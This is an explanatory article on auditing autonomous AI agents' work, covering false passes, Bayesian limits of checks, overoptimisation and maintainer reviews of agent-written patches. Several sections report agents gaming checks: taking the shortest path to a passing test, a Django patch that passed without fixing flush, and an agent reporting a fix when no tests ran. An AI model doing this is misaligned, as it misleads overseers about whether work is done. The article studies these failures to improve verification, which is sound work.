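# Auditing the work of autonomous AI agents: what verification can and cannot establish about safety

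## What it means to audit an AI agent's contribution

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction between them. A person gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the agent reads files, writes and runs code, checks the result, and repeats this process until it stops. Its contribution is whatever it hands over for others to use, such as a code change, a proof, a dataset, an experiment or a report. Auditing a contribution means examining evidence about it and how it was made, and then stating a judgement, which may be "fit for use in this system" or "we cannot tell".

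Code is the easiest kind of contribution to count. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, people propose a change by opening a pull request, which shows the edits and lets the project's maintainers discuss, amend, accept or reject them. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), an article on GitHub's annual statistics, reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million that month. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, as *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) points out, so the true share is, if anything, higher. The figure covers proposed changes and doesn't measure their quality.

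The share can be even larger inside an AI company. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase.

Agents also write proofs of mathematical theorems and of program properties. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which agents built checkers for the answers of automated solvers. They produced 44,653 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step, and 87,245 lines of Rust code. Models produce training data too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) mentions a system that filters the proofs a language model has written and uses the better ones for further training.

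AI agents also do research. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a project in which a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Despite the high score, it was still unclear how much of what people wanted the agents had achieved.

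### Four claims

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a contribution. For code, the usual check is a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A specification is a statement of what the contribution must do, and may be a logical formula or a sentence in an email.

When someone reports that an agent's work "checks out", they may mean any of these:

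1. The check passed.
2. The contribution meets its specification.
3. The specification captures what people wanted.
4. Using the contribution is safe.

People move from the top of this list to the bottom without noticing, but each step down needs evidence that the previous step does not supply. A small invented example illustrates this.

A company sells memberships and asks an agent for a function that deletes expired user records. The specification is one sentence: when the function runs on a given day, it deletes every user whose expiry date lies before that day and leaves every other user alone. The company stores dates as day numbers, counting from 1 January 1970, and lifetime members have no expiry date at all. The agent writes this:

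```
def delete_expired(db, today):
    for user in db.all_users():
        if (user.expires or 0) < today:
            db.delete(user)
```

It also writes two tests. A user whose membership ended yesterday must disappear, and a user whose membership ends tomorrow must stay.

**The check passed.** The agent saves its tests in a folder called `tests`, but the company's test program looks in a folder called `test`. The program finds nothing to run, counts zero failures and shows a green mark, although it has checked nothing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a similar failure in the solver project, where one comparison step compared no files because the file names were wrong. An agent noticed the error and reported it. Anyone who can rerun the check and see what it ran on can settle this claim, so it is the easiest of the four to establish.

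**The contribution meets its specification.** Someone corrects the folder name, and both tests run and pass. But the expression `user.expires or 0` replaces a missing date with zero, which stands for 1 January 1970, so the function deletes every lifetime member even though the specification forbids this. This is a false pass, meaning that a check accepts a wrong contribution. Tests try finitely many inputs, as Lahiri notes, whereas a proof covers every input. An attempt to prove this function correct would have failed on the missing date.

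The tests missed this input because the agent overlooked lifetime members when writing both the code and the tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, treat this as a general weakness of letting the builder supply the evidence, because code and tests based on the same reading of the specification can agree with each other and both be wrong. They add that even a builder who gets the code right tests only the behaviour it considered, so a later change can break other behaviour without the tests catching it.

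**The specification may not capture what people wanted.** The agent repairs the function so that it skips users without an expiry date. The function now does what the specification requires for every user on every day, and a proof could establish this. But the company has always let lapsed members renew within thirty days and keep their settings. Nobody wrote that rule down, so the function deletes the settings on the first morning after a membership expires.

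Comparing the function with the sentence will not reveal this, because the two agree. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a program meets its definitions under stated assumptions, from validation, which checks whether those definitions capture the intended behaviour. A faithful specification covers all the behaviour the task requires. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well agents write specifications, requires a faithful specification to accept everything the task allows and reject everything else.

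This kind of failure can occur even with very short requests. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. It could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. Only the person who asked can say which is right. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which agents wrote security software together with proofs about it. An agent swapped two fields in the step that derives encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Every proof still passed, because the proofs were sound but the properties they established did not rule out the swap. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the same protocol.

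**Using the contribution is safe.** The company adds the thirty days to the specification, and the agent changes the function to match. The function is now correct, meaning that it does what the company wanted on every input it should handle. It runs each night and takes the date from the server's clock. One night a fault sets the clock forty years ahead, so all the dated memberships appear to have lapsed, and the function deletes them. The nightly job can also write to the backups, so it overwrites the good backup with the emptied database.

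The function handled the date it received correctly. Safety here depends on safeguards outside the function, such as a limit on deletions per night or a backup that the job has no permission to touch. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a real database incident with this structure, in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the recovery data. She observes that a warning in the agent's instructions does not remove any of its access.

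Sion and April put most of this into symbols, which help to show where the assumptions sit. Let $R$ be what the stakeholders require, $S$ the written specification, $W$ the assumptions about the environment and $P$ the program. Sound development needs two things:

$$P \models S \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \wedge W \models R$$

The sign $\models$ means "guarantees". The program must guarantee the specification, and the specification together with the assumptions must guarantee the requirement. Passing a test suite $T$, which Sion and April write as $acc_T(P)$, is a separate and much weaker condition, because far more programs pass $T$ than meet $S$. The left-hand formula fails in the case of the lifetime members, and the right-hand one fails in the case of the missing thirty days. The faulty clock breaks neither formula but makes $W$ false, so we can no longer infer $R$ from the right-hand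 formula. Sion and April conclude that verification against the specification can close only the gap between $S$ and $P$, and they leave the remaining gaps to human approval and evidence from actual use.

These formulas do not include harm. A function that is wrong on one input in a million may be safe in a photo gallery but unsafe in an infusion pump. The first version of the deletion function, which deletes lifetime members, is safe on a practice database of invented people. Incorrect work can therefore be safe, and correct work can be unsafe, so a judgement of safety always concerns a contribution in a particular setting.

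### Product, process and organisation

So far we have treated the function as the thing to examine. An auditor can examine a product like this by reading it, testing it or proving things about it. An auditor can also examine the process that produced and approved it, or the organisation that runs that process.

Auditing the process requires records. A trace records an agent's steps, tool calls and results during a task. For the deletion function, it would immediately show that the first test run executed no tests. A provenance record states who or what made a contribution, from which inputs and by which process. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as a system's property of producing and keeping enough trustworthy evidence to support a verdict, and breaks it down into five conditions.

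For some contributions, an auditor who can inspect the product needs to know very little about the process behind it. *The Prover Is the Judge* stresses that a theorem prover shows that a program meets its specification whoever wrote it, so a reader who trusts the prover and the specification does not need to know how many attempts failed first. Jarmak puts more weight on the process. She writes that the visible output is code, but the uncertainty about its quality lies in the system that produced, evaluated and approved it. Even when the tests pass and the list of edits is tidy, an auditor may not know whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

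Whether an auditor can judge a contribution on its own or has to rely on how it was produced seems to depend on the case. A short function with a proof largely allows the first, while a dataset with a million rows or an experimental result that would take weeks to reproduce requires the second. A company that accepts thousands of changes a day also will not study each one closely. It can audit its process to learn roughly how often bad changes get through, which is useful but does not show that any particular change is acceptable.

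An audit also concerns the organisation, because somebody decides who does the checking and what happens when they object. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers. Sion and April adapt all three to agents. The verifier should not share the builder's conversation or working notes, the builder's control program should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's objective should not depend on the builder's success. A record of one task will not normally show whether these conditions hold, so an evaluator, meaning a person or body other than the maker, has to examine how the company works.

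### How this differs from auditing human work

Much of the above would apply to a human programmer, who can also forget lifetime members. The most obvious difference with agents is the volume of code they produce. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared earlier and later adopters of AI coding tools among 718 firms. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews then took longer, involved more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision, so part of the gain never reached the firms' output. In other places, human review seems not to happen. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or were reviewed only by agents. Some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment, so the share that no human read is probably lower.

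An agent's speed makes its work harder to audit. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Colleagues would ordinarily have spent those years reading the work, using it and reporting problems. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there.

Unlike most human authors, a model may also have learned by being scored thousands of times against the same check that will judge its work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes tests, grading rubrics and similar checks as stand-ins for what people intend, and finds that training a model against them widens the gap between the two. Instructions can have a similar but milder effect, because an agent whose task ends when the tests pass has little reason to go further. Miguel de Icaza maintains the open-source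 library SwiftTerm and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he reports that agents still take the shortest path to a passing test. Some capable agents have satisfied a check without doing the task behind it. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the agent had access to the check, which is less often a concern with human authors.

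An engineer who signs off a bridge can lose a licence, and a programmer who keeps submitting careless work loses the trust of colleagues, but an agent has neither to lose. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that can run from a user through an agent to the tools and outside services it calls, and only a person or a company somewhere along that chain can answer for the result. For this reason, De Icaza would accept a patch, whatever produced it, provided that a human contributor understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it. Human work differs only in degree here, since open-source volunteers rarely accept legal liability either, but they do have reputations.

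Some differences between agents and human programmers make the auditor's job easier. A system can log every step an agent takes, which is impossible with a programmer's thoughts, and it is easy to start a second agent that knows nothing of the first one's reasoning. Sion and April tried this on three small services in which they had planted 46 faults. A verifier with a fresh context caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, although it occasionally raised a false alarm by misreading the specification. Using a model from a different provider as the verifier did not improve detection further.

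## How much a passed check should change our confidence

A passed check is evidence that a contribution is correct. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much the pass should change our confidence. It uses the prior $p$, which is the chance that the contribution is correct before anyone runs the check, and two rates. The pass rate $s$ is the share of correct contributions that pass, and the false-pass rate $f$ is the share of wrong contributions that pass.

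Take 1,000 contributions from an agent that gets 60% of such tasks right, and a check that passes 97% of correct work and 30% of wrong work. Of the 600 correct contributions, 582 pass. Of the 400 wrong ones, 120 pass. That makes 702 passes, of which 582 are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.97}{0.6 \times 0.97 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.83$$

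A passed check raises our confidence that a contribution is correct from 0.60 to 0.83, so about one accepted contribution in six is still wrong. A failed check is much stronger evidence. Only 18 of the 298 failing contributions are correct, so our confidence drops to 0.06.

Passing more of the correct work would hardly help, because even with $s = 1$ the probability that passed work is correct is still 0.83. Cutting the false-pass rate to 0.03 would raise it to 0.98. The prior also matters a great deal. If the agent gets only 20% of such tasks right, the probability after a pass is 0.45, so the work is still more likely to be wrong than right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from the years before language models, when repair programs generated large numbers of candidate patches and kept one that passed the tests. In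 two of these systems, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the systems stopped at an early passing patch, widening the search made them find fewer correct repairs.

People rarely know the false-pass rate $f$, and it is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong. In the example, $f$ is 0.3 and that share is 0.17. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) found that 34.4% of passing attempts on five coding benchmarks violated the task, which implies a false-pass rate of about 26% if every failing attempt was wrong.

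### Repeated attempts

The calculation above assumes a single try, but an agent that fails a check usually tries again. Suppose an agent has misunderstood the task, so that everything it writes is wrong, and each try has an independent 0.3 chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one of five tries passes is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. An agent that has understood the task is practically certain to pass within five tries, so we can set that probability to 1:

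$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{a pass within five tries}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.83} \approx 0.64$$

With ten tries the figure is 0.61, and with more it falls towards our starting value of 0.60. If an agent can retry a check without limit, a pass is no evidence of which kind of agent we have.

These figures are for an auditor who knows only that some attempt passed. A trace showing four failures before the pass should leave the auditor much less confident that the agent understood the task, because in this model an agent that understood it would fail four times in a row less than once in a million cases. Real agents also fail for reasons they can fix, so that number should not be taken literally. But the number of failed attempts is still evidence, and a report that gives only the final pass omits it.

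The model also assumes that a misunderstanding persists. If every try were a fresh draw with a 0.6 chance of being correct, the first one to pass would be correct with probability 0.83 however many had failed before it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) provides evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth. In the study, several language models each wrote 200 solutions to each of a set of small programming tasks. The researchers accepted the first solution that passed a short test suite, then applied a much more thorough suite. False passes became more common as the number of tries grew, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a passing solution to one of the harder tasks that remained was more likely to be wrong.

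Whether another try is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass does. When Stroebl and colleagues treated a false pass as four times as bad as a correct solution is good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared. When they treated it as bad enough, the best limit was zero. In our example, the four-to-one ratio means we should accept a pass only if our confidence in the work is above 0.8, so we should accept a pass from a single try and reject one when up to five tries were allowed. All four models are more than two years old, and the limits would be different for stronger ones, but retrying does not lower the chance that the check passes a given piece of wrong work.

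### Optimising against a check

Random retries can at worst reduce our confidence to what it was before the check, provided the check passes correct work more often than wrong work. But when an agent reads the error message and revises its work, the false-pass rate can rise from one try to the next, because some revisions fix the fault while others change only the behaviour that the test examines.

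*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that pass model-written tests are wrong, using 449 real issues from Python projects. A model wrote tests from each issue's description, and the researchers judged the patches by the developers' own tests, which the model never saw. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first drafts passed the generated tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) were wrong. The researchers then let the model revise the other 220 patches, or the generated tests, for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 passed, and 14 of those (63.6%) were wrong. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since the second group contains only those that the model had failed at first. The sample of 22 is also small. When the researchers hid the generated tests and told the model only whether it had passed, 8 of the 14 patches that then passed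 were still wrong.

When work is optimised for a score, a higher score can even be evidence of worse work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime where raising the measured score lowers true quality. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. An experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) generated many candidate programs and kept the one with the highest score. When the score came from running the programs, the true quality of the chosen program kept rising with the number of candidates, to 0.831 at 2,048. When a trained model gave the score, true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, although the score continued to rise. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to belong to a program that the scoring model badly overrates.

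### What a clean record can bound

Sometimes the question is how often a contribution will fail in use. Suppose someone runs it $n$ times and it never fails. If the true failure rate per run is $q$, the chance of this clean record is $(1-q)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at the 5% level, we solve

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

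By what statisticians call the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs let us say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. This means that any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Saying that the rate is 95% likely to be that low would require a prior. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work from 1934 and 1983.

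*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) happens to provide a good test of the rule. The researchers asked five agent systems, running 23 models, to write a missile-launch decision program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed 200 random tests, for which the rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. The researchers then ran each of the 48 on a million more inputs of the same kind, and all stayed within the bound. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times, or just over 1%. That failure rate is still too high for a missile-launch program, and the first 200 tests had not revealed any failures in it.

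The rule holds only if the runs are independent and come from real use. We could run the membership-deletion function three thousand times on a practice database without lifetime members and learn nothing about how it handles lifetime members. Repeating one task has the same defect. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) discusses an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at a single task, and warns against treating such attempts as independent trials. It adds that a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero failures.

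The count of failure-free runs also starts again whenever someone changes the program. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long failure-free run can give confidence that it hasn't. If an agent revises its code forty times in an afternoon, only the runs of the last version count towards the total.

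### Rare and severe failures

For failures that must almost never happen, the required number of runs is impractically large. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical aviation target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

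Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and has seen $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Claiming more requires a strong prior belief based on something else, such as the past success of the development method. But such a record also supports only limited confidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes in ten projects give the eleventh an 11/12 probability of success.

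Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In the records of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Strict reliability targets can still be justified. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

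Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI system, often find zero harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed budget and scoring rule, there is a harm rate below which such a result is not informative evidence of safety. For example, a system that causes harm once in a million trials will get through 10,000 trials without harm 99% of the time, while a harmless one always will. If we were 60% confident that the system was harmless, then by Bayes' theorem the clean result should raise our confidence only to 60.2%. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline behaviour can make the counted event common enough for testing to detect, but someone then has to argue how borderline cases relate to the harm itself.

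Computers can run many simulated tests quickly, which puts some reliability targets within reach. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program handling one input a day could reach their target in about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, and a nightly deletion job is that kind of program. Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that such simulation had moved the limits, and noted that they had never proposed a fixed numerical ceiling. The remaining doubt is then about whether the test equipment works. If there is a 1% chance that the test program would report success whatever happened, like the one that looked in the wrong folder, then at least that 1% of doubt remains after a billion clean runs.

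### When two checks are better than one

Adding a second check can help if the two checks' errors are independent. If each has a false-pass rate of 0.3, both will pass wrong work only $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ of the time, and two passes will raise our confidence from 0.60 to 0.94.

Now suppose the checks share a blind spot. Of every 100 wrong contributions, 20 misread an ambiguous sentence in the specification, and whoever built the checks misread it the same way, so both checks pass all 20. Each check also misses one in eight of the other 80, independently. Each check's false-pass rate is still $20 + 10 = 30$ in 100, so its own record looks no different. But both checks pass $20 + 80/64 \approx 21$ of every 100 wrong contributions, instead of the 9 expected if their errors were fully independent. Confidence after two passes is 0.87, and adding more checks of the same kind can never raise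 it above 0.88, because they would all pass the 20 misreadings.

The experiment by Ron and colleagues shows that agent-written programs can fail on the same inputs. It repeated a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers wrote the same program separately and their versions failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. In the repeat, two or more of the 48 agent-written versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, across different agents and languages. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these versions calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them.

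A majority vote among three versions still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting protected against the one disastrous version, but it couldn't help where two of the three versions shared a mistake.

A common specification is only one cause of shared failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that even versions written in complete isolation will fail together if some inputs are harder than others, because a failure of the first version suggests that the input is hard. This probably applies to checks too, as some faults are hard for any reviewer or test to find. It would fit Sion and April's result that a model from another provider caught no more faults than a fresh copy of the same model.

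When failures are rare, testing also cannot establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in $10^5$ hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in $10^10$ hours. If the true figure were once in $10^7$ hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, even though the system would be about a thousand times less reliable than calculated.

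It therefore helps to specify what is independent of what. Wu and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "independent". If tests stay hidden until the agent has chosen its final patch, the agent can't fit the patch to them, but if the same model wrote the tests, they may reflect the same misreading of the task. Tests written by human developers avoid that problem, but the model may have seen them in training. The same question about independence arises when people run several proof checkers on one proof.

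### What weak checks are good for

A weak check can still be useful. The check in our first example removes 280 of the 400 wrong contributions, along with 18 correct ones, and may take only seconds. A human reviewer who reads only what passes has 702 contributions to read instead of 1,000, and 120 wrong ones to find instead of 400.

Weak checks can also rank candidate answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several of them to pick the best of a model's many answers to a question. Models often produce a correct answer that no one can identify among the others, and combining checks narrowed this gap between producing and identifying correct answers by 14.5% on average. Simply adding the checks' scores together was not enough.

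*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out how to combine a quick check that gives a score between 0 and 1 with a slower one that people trust. The best policy is to accept contributions with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest to the trusted check. The proof assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that contributions with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The scores also have to fall near 0 or 1 often enough to settle cases without the trusted check. A check that gave every contribution in our example a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help separate correct contributions from incorrect ones.

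Using the strong check at every step solved 44.2% of small Sudoku puzzles, with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. A policy that mixed strong and weak checks solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the weak check's scores were less decisive, and cutting strong checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%.

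The policy of Kiyani and colleagues also sends a small random share of the confidently accepted answers to the stronger check, since otherwise nobody would notice if the weaker one had started to accept wrong work. An auditor can do the same. By the rule of three, if a company picks 300 accepted contributions at random, examines them closely and finds nothing wrong, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of what it accepts is wrong in ways that a close examination would detect.

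## What passing tests shows about agent-written code

Most agent-written code has to pass tests before anyone uses it. Researchers have studied false passes, where incorrect code passes its tests, most closely on coding benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. SWE-bench Verified, for years the most widely used benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects.

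Each task starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub and a developer later fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading, which uses two groups of tests that the agent doesn't see. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code, which is evidence that the problem is gone. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and must keep passing, which is evidence that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch fails if any test in either group fails.

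The tests usually come from the developer's own fix. Wu and colleagues point out that a change from fail to pass shows that a test distinguishes the old code from the developer's repaired code. But the test may contain only one example of the behaviour requested in the report, so it may not distinguish a wrong repair from a right one. Measuring which lines the tests run does not rule this out, because a test can run a line without checking what it does.

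Researchers in automated program repair knew about this problem before coding agents existed. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite, whether or not it is correct. Wu and colleagues describe an early audit which found that some archived patches did not pass even the intended tests. The setup for repairing PHP, a programming language, used the patched version of PHP to help determine whether its own tests passed. Another early study found that novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they could see but failed others.

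### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how project maintainers judge patches that pass the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of its tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and the other 31 were a sample of failures. The patches came from five models dating from 2024 to 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

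Maintainers do not always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

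The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Badly written code can still be correct, so a rejection does not always mean that faulty code passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied between models. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. To check whether minor flaws explained the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions, METR repeated the comparison, counting every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level. The AI models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so strictness about details is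 unlikely to explain most of the gap.

METR warns against treating this result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on each pull request, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. However, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The fixes were small, with about 17 changed lines in the average human patch, and the newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

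Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has used a benchmark called FrontierCode to grade newer models on whether a maintainer would merge their work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Hidden tests are only part of the grading. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, since a test that already passed there would not show that the agent had fixed anything. The patch must also change only the parts of the code it needs to, and a language model checks it against the maintainer's written standards. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that misses one scores zero.

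In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to make a program print all its warnings through a single new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. This prints exactly the right text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function, for instance to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had said the code could not be accepted with this problem.

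Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder version with larger tasks. At its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of patches that clear all blockers is at least as high as the score. The scores do not distinguish patches that would fail ordinary tests from those that would pass but still be unwelcome, so they cannot show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

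In the more recent audit by Yao and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, 7.6% of 805 passing attempts by GPT-5.6 on SWE-bench Verified violated a requirement of the task. That is far below METR's figure, but the model is newer and the standard is narrower, since the audit ignored style and checked only the behaviour that the task required. The share was 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of borrowed ones.

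### How a wrong patch passes

A repair to Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows how a test can fail to check what matters. Programs often collect output in memory and send it in batches. Flushing the output sends whatever has collected so far. Django's commands write through a wrapper around the real output stream. Calling `flush` on the wrapper did nothing, and the task was to make it flush the underlying stream.

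Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined a patch by Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model. The agent left `flush` as it was and changed `write`. In simplified form:

```
def write(self, text):
    self.stream.write(text)
    self.stream.flush()      # the agent's addition
```

The project's test does the following:

```
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
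assert stream_flushed        # at any time
```

The last line only checks whether the underlying stream received a flush at some point. With the patch, both writes cause a flush, so the test passes even though the second line still does nothing. Gao traced the flushes and found that none came from that line. When Gao cleared the record after a write and then called `flush`, the patch failed, but the developers' repair and another model's repair passed.

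The patch also broke Django's support for output objects that can write but have no `flush` operation. Every write to such an object now raises an error. The agent had reported the task as done, and the patch had passed the selected test and all the additional official tests that Gao had prepared.

The test has another weakness. When Gao deleted the line `out.flush()` from it, the developers' correct repair still passed, apparently because Python flushes a stream when it disposes of the wrapper, so the test can pass without an explicit call to `flush`. Nobody would notice this from the benchmark results, because with both the wrong patch and the right one, the test fails on the old code and passes on the new.

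This is a single case with a small model, so it does not show how often such patches occur. In two of Gao's other cases, the project already had a test that would have caught the mistake, but it was not among the tests chosen. One patch to pytest, a testing tool, made a search for warnings accept only exact matches, so searching for a general type of warning no longer found more specific ones. The patch passed both selected tests but failed pytest's existing wider tests. Running the full test suite is an obvious first precaution. An auditor should also confirm that the tests ran at all. In one Django case, the agent's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start, so neither test ran, but the agent still reported a fix.

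Checks of security repairs have a similar weakness. A report of a security flaw often includes one input that makes the program crash, and the simplest check of a repair is to run that input again. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 213 such flaws to repair in C and C++ programs. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks under a fuller set of checks. Those checks used other inputs that trigger the same flaw, the project's own tests, and many harmless inputs.

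Testing patches on harmless inputs is useful because a patch can stop a crash by changing what the program does. One agent prevented a crash in a network analysis tool by deleting the code that extracted details of encrypted connections. In another task, Claude Code's patch to a library that loads 3D models stopped the crash but changed the number of faces in the loaded model. For each harmless input, Shen and colleagues compared the patched program's output state, meaning its results after processing the input, with that of a program they had repaired and checked by hand. Without this comparison, the share of tasks counted as solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. They also reviewed by hand all 18 patches by the agent Codex that had failed only this comparison, and found that every one was wrong.

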